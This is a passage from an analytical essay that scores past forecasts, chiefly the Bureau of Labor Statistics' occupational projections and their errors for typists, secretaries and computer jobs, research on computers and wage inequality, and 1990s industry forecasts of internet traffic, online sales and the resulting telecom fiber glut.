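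Hunt and Hunt called it "sheer folly" to base public policy on the chance that clerical jobs might decline. This was sensible advice about clerical workers as a whole, since a government that retrained millions of clerks in 1986 would have wasted much of the money. It was poor advice about typists, whose numbers were already falling. Hunt and Hunt also recommended teaching general skills instead of preparing people for particular jobs, which would have helped a typist in 1986 whichever forecast turned out to be correct.

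## Government projections of occupations

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects employment in several hundred occupations every two years, whereas the university researchers who forecast office jobs each studied the question once. Many people rely on the BLS projections because the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, a guide for students and career counsellors, takes its job prospects from them. Three rounds that the Bureau later evaluated, for 1984–95, 1988–2000 and 1996–2006, cover the years in which computers, and then the web, reached most workplaces.

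### From population to occupations

The Bureau works down from national totals to single occupations. In the 1996–2006 round, which Wyatt describes, the steps were roughly these:

1. Multiply the Census Bureau's population projection by the share of people expected to work or look for work, separately for 136 groups by age, sex, race and ethnicity. The sum is the labor force.
2. Use a model of the whole economy, with full employment assumed, to project GDP and divide it among consumption, investment, trade and government.
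3. Work out how much each industry must produce to meet that demand, and how many workers it will need.
4. Divide each industry's workers among occupations according to its staffing pattern, the share of its workers in each occupation.

The last step amounts to a formula:

jobs in an occupation = sum over all industries of (industry employment × the occupation's share of that industry's workers)

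Suppose an industry employs 2 million people, and 3 percent of them, or 60,000, are typists. If the Bureau expects the industry's employment to grow by 10 percent and the typists' share to fall to 2.4 percent, it projects 52,800 typists.

Technology enters this calculation in two places. Staff have to guess how much each worker will produce in step 3 and how new machines will change the mix of workers in step 4. For 1988–2000, the grid had 258 industries and 491 occupations, and analysts adjusted the shares by judgment, using what they had learned while researching the *Handbook*. They used a common scale to keep their terms consistent. According to Alpert and Auyer, a change of 5 to 9 percent in an occupation's share counted as small, 10 to 19 percent as moderate, and 20 percent or more as significant.

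Typists' share of all American jobs fell by about 60 percent between 1988 and 2000. An analyst could have projected a fall that large, since the scale had no upper limit, but its labels must have made a fall of 20 percent seem like a bold projection.

### The record over three rounds

| | 1984–95 | 1988–2000 | 1996–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected growth in all jobs | 15.0% | 15.3% | 14% |
| Actual growth in all jobs | 21.8% | 21.7% | 14% |
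| Average absolute percent error, by occupation | 24% | 23% | 31% |
| Occupations with the right direction of change | over 70% | about 70% | 67% |

The last column covers a different and smaller set of occupations, so the higher error doesn't show that the Bureau's projections got worse. Managerial occupations, for example, had an average error of 67 percent. The number of managers fell from 8.3 million in 1998 to 5.9 million in 2006, and Wyatt thinks the most likely reason is a narrower official definition of "manager."

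Stekler and Thomas give a much higher average error for 1988–2000, 45 percent, for what seem to be the same 338 occupations. But the individual errors that Alpert and Auyer list average about 23 percent, so the lower figure looks right. Large occupations were easier to project than small ones. The average error was 15 percent for occupations with over 600,000 workers and 33 percent for those with 25,000 to 50,000.

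For broad groups of occupations the 1988–2000 projections did fairly well.

| Occupational group | Projected growth, 1988–2000 | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 24.0% | 39.8% |
| Technicians | 31.3% | 32.8% |
| Managers | 22.0% | 21.9% |
| Service workers | 22.6% | 25.3% |
| Sales workers | 20.0% | 27.9% |
| Clerical workers | 11.9% | 15.8% |
| Craft and repair workers | 10.0% | 11.1% |
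| Operators and laborers | 1.1% | 13.6% |
| Farming, forestry and fishing | −4.8% | 14.1% |
| All jobs | 15.3% | 21.7% |

The Bureau correctly predicted whether employment would rise or fall in eight of the nine groups. All nine grew, so simply predicting growth everywhere would have been right for every group. The Bureau was wrong about farming mostly because a change in definitions classified more kinds of workers under landscaping. It also underestimated total employment by 7.6 million jobs, partly because 2000 was the peak of a boom.

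### Too much automation in factories, too little in offices

The Bureau expected automation to keep the number of operators and laborers nearly flat after 1988, and Alpert and Auyer attribute most of that group's error to this assumption. The Bureau projected that the number of hand packers would fall 12 percent, but it rose 61 percent. It also projected a 44 percent fall in the number of electrical and electronic assemblers, which rose 4 percent. It expected bar-code readers to hold the growth of cashiers to 13 percent, but their number grew 42 percent, adding more jobs than any other occupation. Automation can't account for all of the error for operators and laborers, since truck drivers, bus drivers and other vehicle operators contributed over a third of it. Still, half of the 20 occupations that the Bureau expected to lose the most jobs grew.

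The Bureau made the opposite mistake with secretaries. It projected 385,000 more by 2000, excluding legal and medical secretaries, but their number fell by 59,000. Each secretary worked for more managers, and managers did more of their own typing and filing.

The next table follows several occupations through the three rounds. Each cell gives projected growth and then actual growth, in percent.

| Occupation | 1984–95 | 1988–2000 | 1996–2006 |
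|---|---|---|---|
| Typists and word processors | +4, −28 | −6, −51 | −15, −73 |
| Secretaries | +10, +12 | +13, −2 | −3, +24 |
| Computer operators | +45, +11 | +29, −12 | −32, −55 |
| Computer programmers | +78, +27 | +48, +41 | not compared |
| Bank tellers | +5, +10 | +5, +6 | +1, +11 |
| Travel agents | +47, +37 | +54, −6 | +24, −29 |

The jump in secretaries after 1996 probably reflects a change in categories, because the later figures combine them with executive secretaries and administrative assistants. The Bureau lowered its projection for typists each time, but the number of typists always fell far more than projected.

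The Bureau's projections for travel agents are a good test of whether it learned from experience. In 1988 its staff correctly expected more business travel and higher incomes. They did not foresee that travellers would book online, but hardly anyone did. The projection published in 1997 is harder to excuse, because travellers could already buy airline tickets on the web. The Bureau projected 24 percent more travel agents, but the occupation shrank by 29 percent.

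The Bureau also overestimated employment in most jobs that involved tending computers. It reasoned that more computers would need more operators, programmers and repairers. It projected that the number of data-processing equipment repairers would grow 61 percent from 1988 to 2000, but the number grew 14 percent because the machines broke down less often and many could diagnose their own faults. Programming employment grew more slowly than expected after 1984, partly because better software let ordinary users do some programming themselves.

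Employment of computer systems designers and analysts grew much more than the Bureau expected, although the size of the error is disputable. Alpert and Auyer report that the projection for 2000 was about a million computer-related jobs too low, but they explain in a note that the shortfall came from reclassification. The missing jobs were in three categories that statisticians added later. In 1988 the Bureau projected only one such occupation, systems analysts, and its projection of 617,000 jobs was close to the actual 653,000.

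The new categories don't fully excuse the Bureau's error, because many of the people in them were doing work that barely existed in 1988, and the Bureau deserves some blame for not anticipating it. Some had previously counted as electrical engineers, so a fairer comparison combines electrical engineers, systems analysts and the new categories. The Bureau's figures imply that this group would grow 46 percent, from 0.84 million to 1.23 million, but it grew 140 percent, to about 2.0 million. This comparison is rough because workers from other occupations may also have moved into the new categories. But for the 1984–95 projections, Bureau staff combined the computer categories themselves and still found that employment had grown 181 percent, compared with a projected 64 percent.

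### Wrong about industries, or wrong about staffing

An occupation can shrink because its industry shrinks or because the industry uses fewer people in that job. Bureau staff separated the errors in projecting these two causes by rerunning the calculation twice, once with the actual size of each industry in 2000 and the projected staffing patterns, and once with the projected industry sizes and the actual staffing patterns.

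| Calculation for 2000 | Average error |
|---|---|
| Original projection | 23.2% |
| Perfect knowledge of industry sizes | 22.6% |
| Perfect knowledge of staffing patterns | 9.3% |

Knowing the future staffing patterns, meaning the mix of occupations within each industry, would have removed more than half of the error in the projections, while knowing the future size of every industry would have barely reduced it. Staffing was the main source of error for 54 percent of occupations and industry size for 21 percent. The two mattered about equally for the rest.

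The projection for service station attendants was 137 percent too high, almost entirely because of errors in staffing patterns. With the correct patterns, it would have missed by only 3 percent. Gas stations stayed open, but drivers began to pump their own gas and pay at the pump. For aerospace engineers, the error came mostly from the industry projection. The Bureau expected aerospace manufacturing to grow slightly, but its employment shrank by 3.9 percent a year.

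The Bureau underestimated both total employment and how much word processors would reduce the need for typists. These errors partly cancelled out in its projection for typists, which was 92 percent too high. With the correct industry sizes, the projection would have been 129 percent too high.

The test doesn't isolate the Bureau's errors about technology. Staffing patterns also change when firms hire temporary workers or contract out their cleaning, and Alpert and Auyer name both trends among the causes of error. In medicine, the Bureau underestimated how far large group practices would shift work from doctors to other staff. Technology can also cause an industry error, if new machines let a whole factory produce more with fewer people. The "actual" staffing patterns for 2000 are those of 1998, because the official list of occupations changed in between.

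### Did the Bureau beat a naive forecast?

Stekler and Thomas concluded that the projections for 2000 were in most cases about as accurate as simple extrapolation, while Wyatt concluded that the projections for 2006 were more accurate than extrapolation. The evidence on occupations is nearly the same in both studies, although their conclusions seem contradictory.

Stekler and Thomas evaluated the Bureau's projections of the labor force and industries as well as occupations, and much of their verdict comes from the first two. They ranked 174 industries by projected growth rate and compared the ranking with the actual one. The correlation was 0.64 both for the Bureau's projections and for a naive forecast that assumed each industry would keep growing at its 1976–1988 rate. The Bureau identified 12 of the 20 fastest-growing industries, and the naive forecast identified 13. Computer and data-processing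 services grew fastest, and the naive forecast had ranked it second, while the Bureau had ranked it ninth.

The Bureau's projections for broad occupational groups had an average error of 5.9 percent, compared with 13.8 percent for the naive forecast. Stekler and Thomas could not extrapolate past growth for detailed occupations because the definitions had changed, so they could test only the assumption that each occupation would keep its 1988 share of all jobs.

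Wyatt had enough data to try four naive forecasts on detailed occupations. The dissimilarity index in the table is the percentage of jobs that would have to move to a different occupation for the projected mix of jobs to match the actual one.

| Forecast for 2006 | Dissimilarity index | Average error | Direction right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLS | 7.6% | 26.9% | 66.2% |
| Trend line fitted to 1986–96 | 7.9% | 28.9% | 64.7% |
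| Every occupation keeps its 1996 share | 8.1% | 29.0% | 67.7% |
| Growth of 1991–96 continues | 9.5% | 32.4% | 64.0% |
| Growth of 1986–96 continues | 9.6% | 32.3% | 66.9% |

The Bureau came first on the first two measures and also when Wyatt weighted the errors by the size of the occupation. But its lead over the better naive forecasts was small. A forecast that every occupation would keep its share of jobs scored 8.1 on the index, against the Bureau's 7.6. In the earlier round, the scores were 8.4 and 7.6. So the research behind hundreds of occupational projections reduced the error by 6 to 9 percent compared with assuming no change in the mix of jobs.

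Stekler and Thomas looked at margins like these in two of the three sets of projections and called the results comparable, while Wyatt counted the comparisons in which the projections did better. Wyatt's choice is defensible, since a small improvement may be worth having when millions of people use the figures, but readers will probably take "outperformed" to mean a larger gap.

In the later round, the Bureau's industry projections were also modestly better than the naive forecast, with an average error of 24.7 percent compared with about 26.7 percent. By then the Bureau had become optimistic about technology. It ranked computer and data-processing services first and projected 1.3 million new jobs there by 2006, but the industry added 770,000. It also expected makers of electronic components to add 90,000 workers, but they cut 135,000.

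### Projections that clustered near the average

The Bureau evaluated its 1984–95 and 1988–2000 projections and found both sets too conservative, meaning they stayed too close to average growth. It had expected 5 of the 338 occupations to grow by more than 60 percent from 1988 to 2000, but 39 did. It had projected a decline for only 32 of the 106 occupations that shrank.

This made the career advice less useful than the averages suggest. The Bureau told readers of the 1990–91 *Handbook* that 101 of these occupations would grow about as fast as average. Only 21 did, while 20 declined and 22 grew much faster than average. The advice was more accurate for the 38 occupations projected to grow "much faster than average", of which 25 did.

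In Wyatt's list for 1996–2006, the Bureau again projected too few large losses. It expected only 7 occupations to lose at least a quarter of their jobs, but more than 30 did, even excluding managers, whose numbers the new definitions had reduced. Among those 7, telephone operators, computer operators and proofreaders did lose over a quarter of their jobs, but the number of film projectionists, oil-field laborers and railroad brake operators grew by more than a third.

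In the early 1990s the Bureau responded by widening its scale. A "small" change could now be as much as 10 percent, and a "very large" one was 50 percent or more. Alpert and Auyer expected this to improve accuracy.

Bolder projections may not have been the right remedy. A forecaster who knows little about which occupations will grow fastest should keep most guesses near the average, because bold guesses that turn out wrong produce large errors. The usual rule is that the spread of the forecasts should equal the spread of the outcomes multiplied by the correlation between them. For 1988–2000, Stekler and Thomas found a correlation of 0.43 between the rankings of projected and actual growth. The middle half of actual growth rates covered about 40 percentage points, so the middle half of the projections should have covered about 17, and it covered about 20. By this rough estimate, the Bureau's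 projections were already as bold as its knowledge justified, and it lacked better information about which jobs would change.

### Who foresaw the squeeze on the middle

The projections cover the number of jobs but not pay, and many people felt the change in their pay. The wage advantage of college graduates over high-school graduates shrank in the 1970s and then grew rapidly in the 1980s. Economists later found that middle-paid jobs, mostly clerical and factory work, were becoming a smaller share of employment while low-paid and high-paid jobs expanded.

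The Bureau's own numbers had already indicated the change in the mix of jobs. Grouping the occupations in Alpert and Auyer's evaluation gives the following shares.

| Share of all jobs | 1988 | Projected for 2000 | Actual 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers, professionals and technicians | 26.1% | 28.1% | 28.2% |
| Clerical, craft and factory workers, and laborers | 45.1% | 42.2% | 42.1% |
| Service workers | 15.6% | 16.6% | 16.1% |

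This is one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, partly because some of its errors offset each other. The 1984 projection was less accurate. It showed the middle group falling from 46.1 percent to 44.1 percent by 1995, but the actual figure was 42.7 percent. Readers could have seen the shrinking share of middle-skill jobs in these tables, but the Bureau presented them as career guidance rather than as a warning about inequality.

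John Bishop, a labor economist at Cornell, made the opposite criticism in *Is the Market for College Graduates Headed for a Bust?* (1996), arguing that the Bureau systematically underestimated the growth of skilled jobs. Using a survey of households, he calculated that professional, technical and managerial work accounted for 58 percent of job growth from 1984 to 1995. The Bureau replied that its projections rested on a survey of employers, in which the share was 38.5 percent, close to the 35.5 percent it had projected. The next round supports the Bureau, since the projected share for 1988–2000 was 41 percent and the actual share was 38 percent.

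Forecasts of the value of education were less consistent. Richard Freeman of Harvard argued in *The Overeducated American* (1976) that the country was producing too many graduates and that their prospects would recover only partly, at best, in the 1980s. *Workforce 2000* (Johnston and Packer, 1987), a widely read report from the Hudson Institute, correctly predicted that new jobs would require more schooling. It also predicted few openings at the bottom of the job market, but jobs for home health aides, cashiers and guards multiplied.

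Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research, had come closer in 1960. In *The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?* he reasoned that people would keep the work in which their advantage over machines was greatest. He correctly expected factory and clerical work to shrink as a share of employment and personal services to grow. But he also thought that machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation within 25 years, which was far too soon.

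### Computers and wages

The usual explanation for the rising value of a degree is skill-biased technological change, meaning technology that raises the demand for educated workers faster than for others. Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy gave it a simple form in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963–1987* (1992). Their estimate works out approximately as follows, in percent a year:

growth of the college wage advantage = 3.3 − 0.71 × growth in the supply of graduates relative to other workers

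The wage advantage falls slightly when the relative supply of graduates grows by 5 percent a year, roughly the pace of the 1970s, and rises by 1.5 percent a year when supply growth slows to 2.5 percent, close to the pace of the 1980s. The equation fits the period well even if technological change did not speed up. But the 3.3 is a residual that includes everything that steadily raised demand for graduates, and Katz and Murphy did not observe computers directly.

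In *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (1993), Alan Krueger found that people who used a computer at work earned 10 to 15 percent more than similar people who did not. John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke repeated the analysis with German data in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited* (1997) and found nearly as large an advantage for workers who used pencils or sat down at work. Pencils hadn't raised productivity in the 1980s, so the more likely explanation is that better-paid people tend to have desk jobs, and Krueger's figure can't be taken as the effect of computers.

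David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a more precise account in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They divided jobs into tasks and asked which ones a programmer could write as explicit rules. Computers replace people in these routine tasks, such as bookkeeping or repetitive assembly. They make people more productive in tasks that need judgment or persuasion, such as legal writing or management. They have little effect on physical work that requires adapting to the surroundings, such as cleaning a building or driving a truck.

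To test this, Autor, Levy and Murnane matched government ratings of what each occupation involves to employment data from 1960 to 1998, and found that industries that computerised faster also moved faster from routine tasks towards analysis and communication. They estimated that these shifts could explain about 60 percent of the growth in relative demand for college graduates from 1970 to 1998. Nearly half of that effect came from changes within occupations, as when a secretary stops typing and starts organising events. The Bureau projected only the number of jobs in each occupation, so even accurate projections would have missed these changes.

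The task account explains many of the Bureau's errors. It fits the collapse of typing and typesetting and the unexpected growth in truck driving. It fits electronic assemblers and bank tellers less well, because their jobs were routine but increased up to 2000. It was also published after these outcomes were known, so it is an explanation rather than a forecast. The boundary between routine and other work also moves. In 2010 Google announced that its experimental cars had driven themselves 140,000 miles with only occasional human control.

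David Card and John DiNardo raised the best-known objection in *Skill-Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality* (2002), which was that overall wage inequality rose mainly in the early 1980s and levelled off in the 1990s, even though firms were then buying computers faster than ever. The early rise coincided with a fall in the real value of the minimum wage. Autor, Katz and Melissa Kearney replied in *Trends in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2008) that the gap between high and middle earners had kept widening, while the gap between middle and low earners stopped growing after the 1980s. That is roughly what the task account implies, although the minimum wage remains a good explanation for much of the change in the lowest earners' wages.

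Trade is the other main rival explanation for the job losses. Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimated in *The China Syndrome* (2013) that Chinese imports explained about a quarter of the decline in American manufacturing employment from 1990 to 2007. Garment sewing is a clear example in the Bureau's figures. The Bureau projected that these jobs would fall 14 percent from 1988 to 2000, but they fell 52 percent. If it had used the correct size of the clothing industry, its projection would have missed the actual number of jobs by 14 percent instead of 79. The Bureau had expected imports and labor-saving machinery to reduce these jobs, but it underestimated how quickly the industry would shrink.

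## Industry forecasts of internet users, traffic and online sales

Anyone forecasting the internet market in 1995 had only two or three years of figures from a network that had just opened to business, whereas the Bureau of Labor Statistics could project jobs from decades of employment data. Research firms such as Forrester, International Data Corporation (IDC) and Gartner sold internet forecasts to companies that were deciding whether to open an online shop or lay cable. The firms usually published a headline number and kept the calculation for paying clients, so outsiders can check a forecast's accuracy more easily than they can work out how the firm reached it.

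### A curve with an unknown ceiling

The simplest forecast of a new market multiplies three guesses: how many people could ever use the product, what share of them will have adopted it by the target year, and how much each will spend. For the second guess, forecasters often use the logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off:

users in year t = K / (1 + e^(−r × (t − m)))

K is the ceiling (the number of users once the market is full), m is the year when half of them have joined, and r sets the speed of growth. The number of users grows at a rate of r × (1 − users / K). Growth is 99 percent of r when 1 percent of the eventual users have joined, and 90 percent of r when 10 percent have. So the ceiling barely affects the early data, and an early forecaster has only those data to estimate the ceiling from.

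The U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* (1998) gives 1.8 million internet hosts (computers connected to the internet) in July 1993, then 3.2, 6.6 and 12.9 million in the next three years. The table shows three logistic curves fitted to those four counts, each with a different ceiling. All figures are in millions.

| Assumed ceiling | 1996 | 1997 | 2000 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
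| 50 | 12.5 | 20.7 | 44 | 50 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 22.7 | 71 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 12.8 | 24.7 | 159 | 844 |

Every curve is within about 7 percent of every count from 1993 to 1996, so nobody could have used those counts to choose between the curves, but their forecasts for 2005 differ by a factor of 17.

One more year of data would have made the forecast less accurate. The survey counted 19.5 million hosts in July 1997, which is below all three curves and closest to the one with the lowest ceiling. A logistic curve drawn exactly through the counts for 1995, 1996 and 1997 levels off at 28 million hosts, but the survey counted about 93 million by July 2000.

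Extending a past growth rate without assuming a ceiling is no safer. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) gives the example of modems, the devices that send data over telephone lines. Their number in the United States grew about 60 percent a year from 1965 to 1970, to more than 150,000. At that rate, Americans would have owned 200 billion modems by the end of 2000. But forecasters around 1970 predicted that growth would slow to 25 to 30 percent a year, and growth in the 1970s seems to have matched their projections.

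Some researchers tried to forecast traffic from prices instead. Lanning, O'Donnell and Neuman (1999), in *A Taxonomy of Communications Demand*, argued that new uses of the network were making conventional traffic forecasts unreliable, and proposed estimating how strongly demand responds to the price of capacity. If every halving of the price multiplies use by 2.8, for example, a forecaster can calculate future use from a predicted price. The forecast then depends on extrapolating both the price and the response to it, and the response to past price cuts may not hold for services that don't exist yet.

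### Too few users, then too many

In 1995 Forrester projected that the internet would have 34.9 million users worldwide by 1998. The actual number was above 100 million, so the forecast was at least 65 percent too low. Elon University's database of early internet predictions includes this forecast, taken from a 1999 magazine article by Evan Schwartz on the five worst predictions of the internet age. Schwartz mocked the forecast for including a decimal point. He also thought the low estimates had done harm by letting companies believe they could safely wait before going online.

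Schwartz was collecting failures, so Forrester's number isn't evidence of what forecasters typically expected. Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak, who taught management at Vanderbilt University, made the opposite mistake. They wrote in 1994 that the internet had 15 to 20 million users and was projected to have more than 500 million by the end of the century, according to Elon University's copy of their article. It had roughly 400 million in 2000. The projection probably extended a trend they mentioned, that the internet had doubled in size every year since 1986. Five more doublings would turn 15 to 20 million users into 480 to 640 million.

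Forecasters disagreed about how many people already used the internet. Hoffman and Novak's figure for 1994 is at least five times the Commerce Department's figure of 3 million for the same year. Some counts probably included everyone who could exchange email with the internet, while others included only people with a full connection. An error of that size in the starting number carries through to every later year of a forecast.

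The Commerce Department's 1998 report also contains the most accurate forecast of internet users from the period. It said that some experts expected one billion people to be online by 2005, and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, later estimated that about that many were. The department counted 100 million users at the end of 1997, more than double the number a year earlier. Reaching a billion in eight years required growth of only about a third a year, so the forecast correctly assumed that growth would slow sharply.

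### Traffic that doubled every 100 days

The same report contains one of the most damaging errors in the record: "Traffic on the Internet has been doubling every 100 days." At that rate, traffic would multiply by about 12.6 every year (2^3.65, because a year has 3.65 periods of 100 days). After three years it would be nearly 2,000 times as large, compared with 8 times if it doubled once a year.

The Commerce Department credited the estimate to UUNET, a subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom and one of the largest carriers of internet traffic. In *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* (2002), Yochi Dreazen of the *Wall Street Journal* traced the first formal mention to a 1997 paper by Inktomi, which sold software for relieving congested networks. The paper quoted UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell. Dreazen found that WorldCom was the only source for the claim in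 reports by the Commerce Department and the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator.

The figure gained authority as it spread. In April 1998 the Associated Press attributed it to "the government" in its opening sentence. A month later *Internet Info for Real People* (1998), a column in Connecticut's Newtown Bee, singled it out as the report's memorable line. According to ClickZ, a trade publication, companies and analysts copied it unrevised into share prospectuses, investor presentations and industry reports. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote in a 2000 book that data traffic had been doubling every 90 days in 1999. In September 2000 UUNET's chief operating officer was still telling reporters that usage had doubled every three months for five years.

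Some of this confusion came from mixing up traffic with capacity, the amount of data a network could carry if it were full. People familiar with UUNET told Dreazen that the company routinely counted capacity as traffic. WorldCom conceded in 2002 that traffic had rarely if ever doubled every 100 days, but denied misleading anyone and said the figure referred to its network's capacity. O'Dell's statements fit that account. He said in May 2000 that UUNET's capacity was doubling every four months, and wrote at the end of that year that traffic was doubling annually while capacity grew eightfold (Odlyzko 2010, *historical query concerning the Internet bubble*).

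### How Coffman and Odlyzko measured it

Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at the telephone company AT&T, tried in 1998 to find the true growth rate of internet traffic. For the period up to the end of 1994, they had exact statistics from the government's NSFNET. After it closed, most private carriers kept their figures secret, so Coffman and Odlyzko made estimates from the networks that did release data and from other indirect evidence. They gave ranges where they were unsure.

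| December | Traffic on US internet backbones (terabytes a month) |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 |
| 1992 | 4.4 |
| 1994 | 16.3 |
| 1996 | 1,500 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 |

Internet traffic grew about 92-fold between the end of 1994 and the end of 1996, or nearly tenfold a year. UUNET's rate of doubling every 100 days was therefore roughly right for those two years, when web browsers arrived and services began to charge a flat monthly fee. Over the next four years traffic grew between 13-fold and 23-fold, or about doubled each year. If it had kept doubling every 100 days from the end of 1996, it would have reached 37 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000, more than a thousand times the actual amount.

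Even without Coffman and Odlyzko's data, the claim that internet traffic doubled every three months looked wrong. Doubling at that rate means growing 16-fold a year. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko applied that growth to 1994 traffic for six years and divided the result among 500 million users, which gave 1.5 million bits a second for every person, day and night. Most of those people had modems that could transmit at most 28,000 bits a second and used them for less than an hour a day.

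Carriers also expected explosive growth because they believed users would quickly fill any new capacity. In May 1998 JANET, the British academic network, doubled its link to North America and announced that usage of the new capacity had been "brisk". But Coffman and Odlyzko checked its daily records and found that traffic had risen by less than a third. The Swiss academic network tripled its link across the Atlantic in late 1998. Its traffic briefly grew faster, then returned to its usual growth rate, which averaged 88 percent a year from 1996 to early 2001.

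In *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998), Coffman and Odlyzko predicted that American data traffic would overtake voice traffic around 2002 if growth continued at the same rate. At the end of 2000, voice traffic was still 53,000 terabytes a month and data traffic of all kinds was between 29,000 and 49,000, so the crossover probably came in 2001, about a year earlier than they predicted. Their forecast was more accurate than the industry's because they measured the trend before extrapolating from it.

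### Online shopping

In September 1999 Forrester projected that online retail sales in the United States would reach $184 billion in 2004. By the U.S. Census Bureau's count, they were about $70 billion that year, or 2 percent of all retail sales. The bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026) begins in the last quarter of 1999, when the online share was 0.6 percent. The share was 1.0 percent at the end of 2000 and 1.5 percent at the end of 2002.

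Forrester, however, defined retail more broadly than the Census Bureau did. It included leisure travel, whereas the Bureau leaves out travel agencies and ticket sellers because it does not classify them as retailers. Forrester's later count for 2004, made with the retailers' association Shop.org, was about $141 billion including travel. The forecast was 30 percent higher than that count and 160 percent higher than the Census figure. The lower error is the fairer one, although it compares Forrester's forecast with a count that Forrester helped produce.

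Online shopping kept growing, and in the second quarter of 2026 it accounted for 17.1 percent of retail sales, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026). PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026) puts the share for the third quarter at nearly 18 percent, with online sales up 10.4 percent from a year earlier and all retail sales up 5.6 percent. A prediction in 1999 that Americans would buy a large part of their goods online would have been right, but the change took longer than the five years some investors expected.

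### Sales between businesses

The largest forecasts, which are also the hardest to score for accuracy, were about business-to-business trade, because businesses buy far more from one another than households buy from shops.

| Forecaster and date | What it covered | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, 1998 | Trade between businesses over the internet in 2002 | over $300 billion |
| IBM, 1998 | Electronic commerce in 2000 | $200 billion |
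| IDC, 1999 | Worldwide "internet economy" in 2003 | nearly $3 trillion |
| Gartner, January 2000 | Worldwide business-to-business trade in 2004 | $7.29 trillion |

Of these forecasts, only the Commerce Department's can reasonably be compared with official figures. The Census Bureau found that in 2002 American manufacturers shipped about $750 billion of goods ordered online and wholesalers sold about $320 billion, for a total of roughly $1.1 trillion. The forecast therefore appears to have been more than 70 percent too low, which is surprising given that it was made at the height of internet enthusiasm.

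The U.S. Census Bureau's $1.1 trillion includes any sale agreed over an electronic network, while the Commerce Department had forecast only trade over the internet. The Census figure therefore includes electronic data interchange, the private links between computers that large companies had used since before the web to send orders and invoices in a standard format. If private links carried 70 percent of the total, about $320 billion went over the internet and the forecast was almost exact. If they carried 90 percent, about $107 billion went over the internet and the forecast was nearly three times the actual amount. Private links carried most wholesale orders, but their share of all sales is too uncertain to rule out either result. The forecast is also similar to the $327 billion that Forrester had predicted in 1997, so the two shouldn't count as independent successes or failures.

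Double counting inflates the totals further. Suppose a steelmaker sells $100 of steel to a parts maker, which sells a $300 part to a carmaker, which sells a $1,000 car to a dealer. If all three orders go through a website, business-to-business sales total $1,400, but the economy has produced only $1,000 of goods. A forecast of trillions of dollars in such sales can therefore sound as if the internet will account for a large share of GDP, when it means only that companies will place their existing orders online.

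IDC forecast a still broader category, the "internet economy". ClickZ's *Internet Pumps $507 Billion into US Economy* describes it as online commerce plus spending on computers, networks and other infrastructure. No statistical agency measures that total or worldwide business-to-business trade as Gartner defined it, so neither forecast can be properly checked.

Loose categories also made it easy to say that growth had beaten the forecasts. In 1999 Cisco, which made network equipment, paid for a University of Texas study that put American electronic commerce in 1998 above $102 billion, including $58 billion from travel and share trading. Internet News' *Study Reveals Bustling Internet Economy* (1999) reported that this easily surpassed IBM's prediction of $200 billion by 2000, although it was only about half that amount. The U.S. Department of Commerce also wrote in its 1999 report that electronic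 commerce had grown beyond almost everyone's expectations, at a time when shoppers were spending less than 1 percent of their retail dollars online.

### Networks built for traffic that did not come

Of these forecasts, the one for traffic cost the most money. In *What caused the telecom crash*, Odlyzko estimates that carriers increased their miles of long-distance fiber fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Over the same period, engineers learned to send many more colors of light down each strand, which raised a fiber's potential capacity about 100-fold. Together, these changes increased the country's potential capacity about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

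Demand grew so little because the internet was a small part of the network. In 1997 it used about 10 percent of long-distance capacity and was growing 100 percent a year. Companies' private data lines used 45 percent and were growing 40 percent a year, and telephone calls used the other 45 percent and were growing 10 percent. Four years at those rates gives

0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 4.0

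If internet traffic had instead multiplied by 12.6 each year, the total would have risen almost 2,500 times, and 500 times the capacity would not have been enough. So the building plans were reasonable for someone who believed the forecast.

Each company also planned as if it would win the customers. Northwestern University economist Shane Greenstein told Gerena for *Beyond the Turmoil* (2003) that several firms had made large investments without coordination, all expecting huge demand. In Washington, D.C., so many of them dug up the same streets that the mayor suspended trenching. The price of a fast link between Los Angeles and New York fell from $1.8 million a year in 2000 to $194,000 in 2002. Dreazen reports that by then carriers were using only 2.7 percent of the fiber they had installed. Global Crossing, Williams Communications and many others went bankrupt, and a transatlantic cable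 that 360networks had built for $850 million sold for $18 million.

Odlyzko estimated that investors wasted $150 billion in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere on networks nobody needed at the time. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) quotes the estimate from *The Economist*. The figures overstate the loss to society because customers gained from the low prices. For example, US LEC, a small carrier in North Carolina, expanded across 11 states by leasing cheap capacity from its struggling rivals.

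The building boom had other causes besides the false forecast. In *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) agree that market forecasts were highly inaccurate but argue that the boom can't be explained without changes in technology and regulation. A 1996 law had opened telephone markets to new competitors. Gerena quotes a 2002 speech in which Solveig Singleton, a policy analyst at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, argued that regulators had led investors to expect protection for weak competitors. A correct traffic forecast would probably have made the boom smaller without preventing it.

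### Right about the internet, wrong about profits

A carrier could have been right about traffic and still lost revenue. According to Dreazen, the price of capacity fell about 65 percent a year in 2001 and 2002. If a carrier's traffic doubled each year, as Coffman and Odlyzko estimated, while its price fell by 65 percent, its revenue would be 2 × 0.35 = 0.7 of the previous year's, a 30 percent decline.

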